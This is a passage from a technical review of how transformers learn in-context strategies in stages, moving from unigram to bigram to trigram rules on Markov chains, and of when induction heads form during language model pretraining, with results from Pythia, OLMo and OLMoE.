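Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order without following the circuits. They treat training as a Bayesian choice between a predictor that memorises the training list and one that generalises. After t updates, the preference for memorising is

log odds = γ · t^(1 − α) · (loss gap) − (complexity gap).

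The loss gap is how much memorising lowers the loss on the training list. Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. The only other fitted values are α and γ.

Early in training, the complexity gap dominates, so the formula favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The loss term grows with t, so the formula eventually favours memorising. This explains why generalisation can be temporary, and it implies that the changeover time grows faster than linearly with K. The formula also fitted wider networks, which memorised more, with a smaller complexity penalty.

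Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, labelling, and predicting draws from an urn. It reproduced the networks' predictions very well, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. Urn draws are independent, so the unigram rule is the right way to generalise there. The experiments therefore don't show why a network learns the unigram rule before the bigram rule. Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending the formula to all four Markov predictors for later work, and expect this to be straightforward.

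The extension would have to include the loss as well as complexity. The bigram rule is a short program however many chains are on the list, whereas recognition with 50 chains requires storing 4,500 probabilities. If networks learned predictors in order of program length alone, they would learn the bigram rule second at 50 chains, but it doesn't appear at all in the runs of Gibson and colleagues.

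The formula could still account for this. A predictor that is more complex than the bigram rule but fits much better can overtake the unigram rule first, so the bigram rule is never preferred. Unigram recognition may also be simpler than the bigram rule if simplicity is measured by how far the weights have to move, not by program length.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that telling the network the chain's identity should favour memorisation, either by speeding up the memorising circuit (the race) or by making memorising simpler (the trade-off). Their predictions differ for the other test, slowing the gradient of previous-token attention. This leaves every predictor's loss and complexity unchanged, so the trade-off gives no reason for the threshold to move unless its fitted numbers also change. The race predicts the shift that Gibson and colleagues found.

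At K = 94, networks that differed only in their random seeds split into two groups. This also favours the race, because a network that averaged the predictors according to their odds should blend them where the odds are nearly even. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the time at which copying forms depends exponentially on a starting weight, so small differences at the start can decide the outcome.

The trade-off may better describe the later change from the bigram rule to recognition, since by then the network has formed the induction head and recognition still offers a lower loss. With ten tokens and a context of 256, the bigram rule's estimation error adds about 0.18 nats to the loss, and recognition can remove most of that. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying already gives the right answer, and their networks stopped copying only when weight decay was stronger on the attention weights than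 on the other weights. The Markov task doesn't need this uneven weight decay for the network to switch to recognition.

The accounts differ again for very long lists. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues rules out a changeover only when memorising no longer lowers the loss. An ideal recogniser would still have a clear advantage at 7,000 chains, so the formula predicts a very late changeover rather than none. Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to limited storage, mainly in the second feedforward block. In a reduced model of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from this block lowered the threshold about tenfold. Training networks of several sizes on lists of around 10,000 chains, for much longer than the bigram rule takes to form, would test whether the limit is real.

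A shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the order. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) proves, for a mixture of topics, that no learner can specialise in the topics on a fixed list until it has seen more tokens than the data process has parameters. A list of 94 ten-token chains has 8,460 parameters, and a single update in the runs of Gibson and colleagues supplies 32,768 tokens. If the same limit holds for Markov chains, these networks would pass it in the first update. Even with 7,000 chains, they would pass it after about 20 updates, long before they leave the unigram rule.

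## Do the stages appear with longer memory and in language models?

The trigram rule extends the bigram rule by matching the last two tokens, and the 4-gram rule matches the last three. They suit chains in which the next token depends on the previous two or three tokens, respectively. If networks learn simple rules before complex ones, training on these chains should pause more often than on chains with shorter memory.

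### Chains with longer memory

Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with three heads per layer on chains where each pair of tokens has its own next-token probabilities, drawn from the flat prior. They used sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate a thousand times higher than in their first-order runs. The models' predictions were closest to the uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram rules in turn. The loss had long plateaus with sudden drops between them, and ended close to the optimum. Networks with a single head per layer never got past the bigram rule. The trigram rule requires matching two tokens, and a single first-layer head outputs only a weighted average of them, which attention alone can't easily separate.

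The runs in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* show what the heads do at each stage. The task had five tokens and sequences of length 32. The network had two first-layer heads and was trained for 16,384 Adam updates at a learning rate of 0.01. The paper's simplified transformer starts at the unigram rule, so its loss curve has no uniform stage.

1. On the first plateau, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens.
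2. On the second, both attended to the previous token, so the network followed the bigram rule and one head duplicated the other.
3. One head then moved to the token two steps back, and the loss dropped towards the level of the trigram rule.

On 4-gram chains, the loss flattened near the levels of the unigram, bigram and trigram rules before it reached the 4-gram level. A more standard attention-only transformer, trained on trigram chains over three tokens, passed through the same plateaus. In some of those runs, only one head had learned to attend to the previous token by the second plateau, while the other had not yet formed an attention pattern.

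The label "trigram" is only approximate for sequences this short. Five tokens make 25 possible pairs, so each pair occurs on average little more than once in 32 positions. A rule that counted only full matches would often rely on a single observation. A network can predict better by also giving some weight to partial matches, as soft matching does.

The bigram stage also depends on the architecture. When the trigram network had feedforward blocks, it plateaued only once, at the unigram level, and then a single head learned to attend to both of the last two tokens. A feedforward block can turn a blend of two tokens into a code for the pair, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* also uses one to handle longer memory with one head per layer. In first-order chains, by contrast, feedforward blocks left the stages unchanged. The unigram stage appeared with and without these blocks, as we would expect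 if it comes from the even attention at the start of training. In longer-memory chains, some networks seem able to skip the intermediate bigram stage.

### Why the most recent token comes first

A network that can fetch only one earlier token could match on either the last token or the one before it. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* points out that neither is more important under a uniform prior, because each combination of earlier tokens has its own independent list of next-token probabilities.

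For two tokens and the flat prior, we can check this with the chi-squared mutual information, which appeared in the first layer's gradient in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. On average, it is 0.114 between the next token and the last one, and 0.122 between the next token and the one before that, so the older token is, if anything, slightly more informative.

Yet in five runs with different random seeds, no network attended to the older token first. The paper conjectures that the last token is easier to use because the skip connection, which carries each position's own token past the attention layer, already supplies it at the position that makes the prediction. The earlier positions then only need the token one step back.

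Matching on the older token requires a more complex network because the last position has to fetch the token one step back, while earlier positions have to fetch the token two steps back. A head that always looks back the same distance can't do both, so the network needs either an extra head or a first-layer pattern that treats the last position differently. The paper constructs such a pattern, but it works only if all sequences have the same length.

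The two rules estimate equally many numbers from the context and are about equally informative, so neither property explains the order in which the model learned them. The model first learned the rule with the simpler circuit. This is evidence about what "simple" means in gradient training, but it comes from a handful of runs, and the paper did not test the conjecture by removing the skip connection. When rules differ in informativeness, that can also decide the order, as in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*.

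### Two kinds of frequency in a language model

A language model can store in its weights that "the" is common in English and often follows "of", whereas a network in the Markov task has to read such statistics off the context. The language model can therefore predict from unigram frequencies with a fixed output and from bigram frequencies with a table indexed by the current token, without using attention. Reading bigram statistics off the context still takes an induction head, so the Markov network has no bigram rule this simple.

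Several studies from 2024 found that language models learn the n-gram statistics of their training data in order of length. T. Nguyen, in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, reported that models learn simple n-gram patterns before more complex ones. For 68 to 79 per cent of predictions, at least one rule built from training-set n-grams gave the same most likely token as the model. Belrose and co-authors, in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. They measured the KL divergence between Pythia's outputs and the predictions of unigram and bigram models, and found that the outputs moved closer to these predictions during training, then away from them.

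Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the probability that each checkpoint assigned to words in English sentences that were not in the training data, then correlated the log probabilities with those of n-gram models, for n from 1 to 5, built from the same training text. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, most of all in the largest models.

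Michaelov and colleagues' models included Mamba and RWKV, which lack standard attention and instead carry information forward in a running state. These went through the same phases as the transformers, so uniform attention at the start of training can't be the general reason language models learn stored unigram frequencies first. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the prediction task itself may be the deciding factor.

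The evidence for the unigram stage is stronger than for the later ones. When unigram frequency had its greatest influence, a regression on unigram frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. After that the fit dropped sharply. A later peak in the correlation with trigrams doesn't show that the model ever predicted like a trigram model, because the n-gram probabilities are correlated with one another. In the Markov runs, by contrast, the loss settled at the level each rule would give.

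Models also keep using stored frequencies after the early phase. In the regressions, unigram frequency still had some weight late in training, even after accounting for 5-gram probability. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that a single direction in the model encodes how common each token is. In Pythia models, this encoding was absent at the start of training and nearly complete within a few thousand updates. The finished Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all have it.

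None of this shows whether language models also go through a stage of counting tokens in the current text. Michaelov and colleagues tested single sentences, where few words repeat, so such a stage would hardly be visible. Their similarity measure comes closest to capturing it, because it compares a word with the average of the word vectors in its context, much as a network at the unigram stage averages its context evenly. The measure's influence rose early, together with that of unigram frequency, and remained after the regression accounted for the n-grams. But this correlation doesn't show that the models compute such an average.

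### When induction heads form in pretraining

Earlier work on language models found that induction heads appear after the models have learned the bigram statistics of their training text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied what determines when the heads appear. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context length N. They also measured six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

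To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after it in the first copy. They fitted three straight segments to the best head's score over training and took the end of the first, flat segment as the point when induction heads emerged.

Across 35 models, the number of updates before that point followed

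updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × N^0.62).

Its predictions, converted to numbers of tokens, correlated with the measured ones at 0.986. In tests on held-out models, the formula usually explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance. Model size made no significant difference, so a network with 24 layers formed its first induction heads about as early as one with two. The formula gives, for example:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates | Tokens |
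|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2,200 | 71 million |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Larger batches and longer contexts bring induction heads forward in updates but delay them in tokens.

When the context quadruples, the formula predicts about 2.4 times fewer updates, whereas the drift theory that Gibson and colleagues derived for Markov chains predicts roughly three times more under plain gradient descent. When the network was trained with AdamW to predict every token, the longer context hardly changed the number of updates.

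Aoyama and colleagues name three effects of a longer context. Each update uses more tokens, the text contains more repeated word pairs, and the right earlier token is harder to find among more candidates. In their language models the first two seem to dominate, although they report some evidence of the third. In a Markov chain, the share of positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token doesn't depend on the context length, so the second effect is missing.

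### How much repetition an induction head needs

Induction heads help predict ordinary text when word pairs recur. With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues also varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair. With a larger share, the heads became stronger but started to form at about the same time. When only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeat, no heads formed.

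To control repetition more exactly, they generated text from a fixed table of English bigram statistics and added repeats to the second half of each sequence. Two numbers described the repeats:

- *Frequency* is the share of positions where the current token has already occurred with a different token after it.
- *Reliability* is how often that same token follows again.

They trained 60 models on different combinations of the two. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency, and with a reliability of 0.1 no induction heads formed at any frequency. The fitted boundary is

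reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If copying is possible at one position in ten, the copy has to be right about 37 per cent of the time, rising to about 89 per cent if copying is possible at one position in a hundred.

Markov chains from the flat prior have a high frequency on the same scale, because nearly every token in a long sequence has occurred before. Their reliability averages about 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of distinct tokens, or 0.67 for two tokens and 0.18 for ten. Ten-token chains are therefore just above the fitted boundary of about 0.16, and the networks of Gibson and colleagues form induction heads on them. The comparison is rough, because the boundary comes from text with 10,000 tokens and fixed statistics, where a model can also predict from its weights.

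The last experiments replaced the English table with nine artificial ones. The tables differed in whether the next token depended on the current one, whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, and how uneven the token frequencies were. When tokens were independent, no induction heads formed according to the attention measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. This fits the drift theory, in which independent tokens push neither half of the circuit, but other measures showed partial copying in some of these models.

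Uneven token frequencies helped induction heads form close to the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only on the table that combined dependence between neighbours, categories, and the steep frequency distribution of natural language, in which a few tokens are very common. In the Markov task, however, a useful unigram signal slowed the circuit's formation. These results are compatible because a fixed frequency distribution doesn't require counting tokens in the context, so it need not occupy the first attention layer. The experiment with uneven frequencies also measured only whether heads formed, not how soon.

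### Circuits in three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed individual heads through the training of three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters in total. Xu tested ten checkpoints of each model on sequences in which a random pair of tokens A B occurred once and A later appeared again. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the earlier B was, on average, at least 50 times its attention to other positions.

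Pythia had at least three induction heads by 6 billion tokens of training, OLMo by 23 billion and OLMoE by 20 billion. Two thirds of the heads in each model's final circuit had appeared within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training.

The Pythia result agrees with the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which places the onset at about 0.8 billion tokens. In Xu's data, the strongest induction head showed no preference for the earlier B at 0.5 billion tokens, a roughly fourfold preference at 1.1 billion, and a 172-fold preference at 6.3 billion. The formula's fit included this Pythia model, so the agreement is not fully independent.

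These checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt the change was. The Pythia set has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and the earliest published OLMoE checkpoint, at 20 billion, already contains induction heads. In the Markov runs, Edelman and colleagues could watch the second drop as it happened.

The data do contain one sign of hidden change before the circuit appears. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's output used across the test sequences. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head had any preference for the earlier B. Similarly, on the unigram plateau of the Markov task, the first layer changes while the loss barely moves. However, Xu's measure responds to any kind of specialisation, so the early rise may be unrelated to induction.

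As in the Markov task, it is unclear which half of the circuit forms first in language models. Xu recorded when 30 heads attended strongly to the previous token. In Pythia and OLMoE, this happened at the same checkpoint where the first induction heads appeared. In OLMo, it happened only at 117 billion tokens, well after the first induction heads. But an induction head needs only one such head in an earlier layer, so the time when 30 exist is weak evidence of which half formed first.

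A small Markov network keeps its induction head unless it starts to memorise chains, but in the larger models the set of induction heads changed during training. Only about a third of the heads in the first or final induction circuit were in both. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE each had more than 150 times the average attention on the earlier B, but ended training with no more than three times the average. In OLMo, the circuit gained heads and lost none.

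A language model has many heads, so some can average the context while others learn to copy, and the possible conflict over the Markov networks' single first-layer head need not arise. A language model also learns stored bigrams and longer patterns between its first frequency predictions and its first induction heads, and these processes may overlap. In Pythia, the frequency direction took up to a few thousand updates to settle, and induction heads had already passed Xu's threshold by update 3,000.
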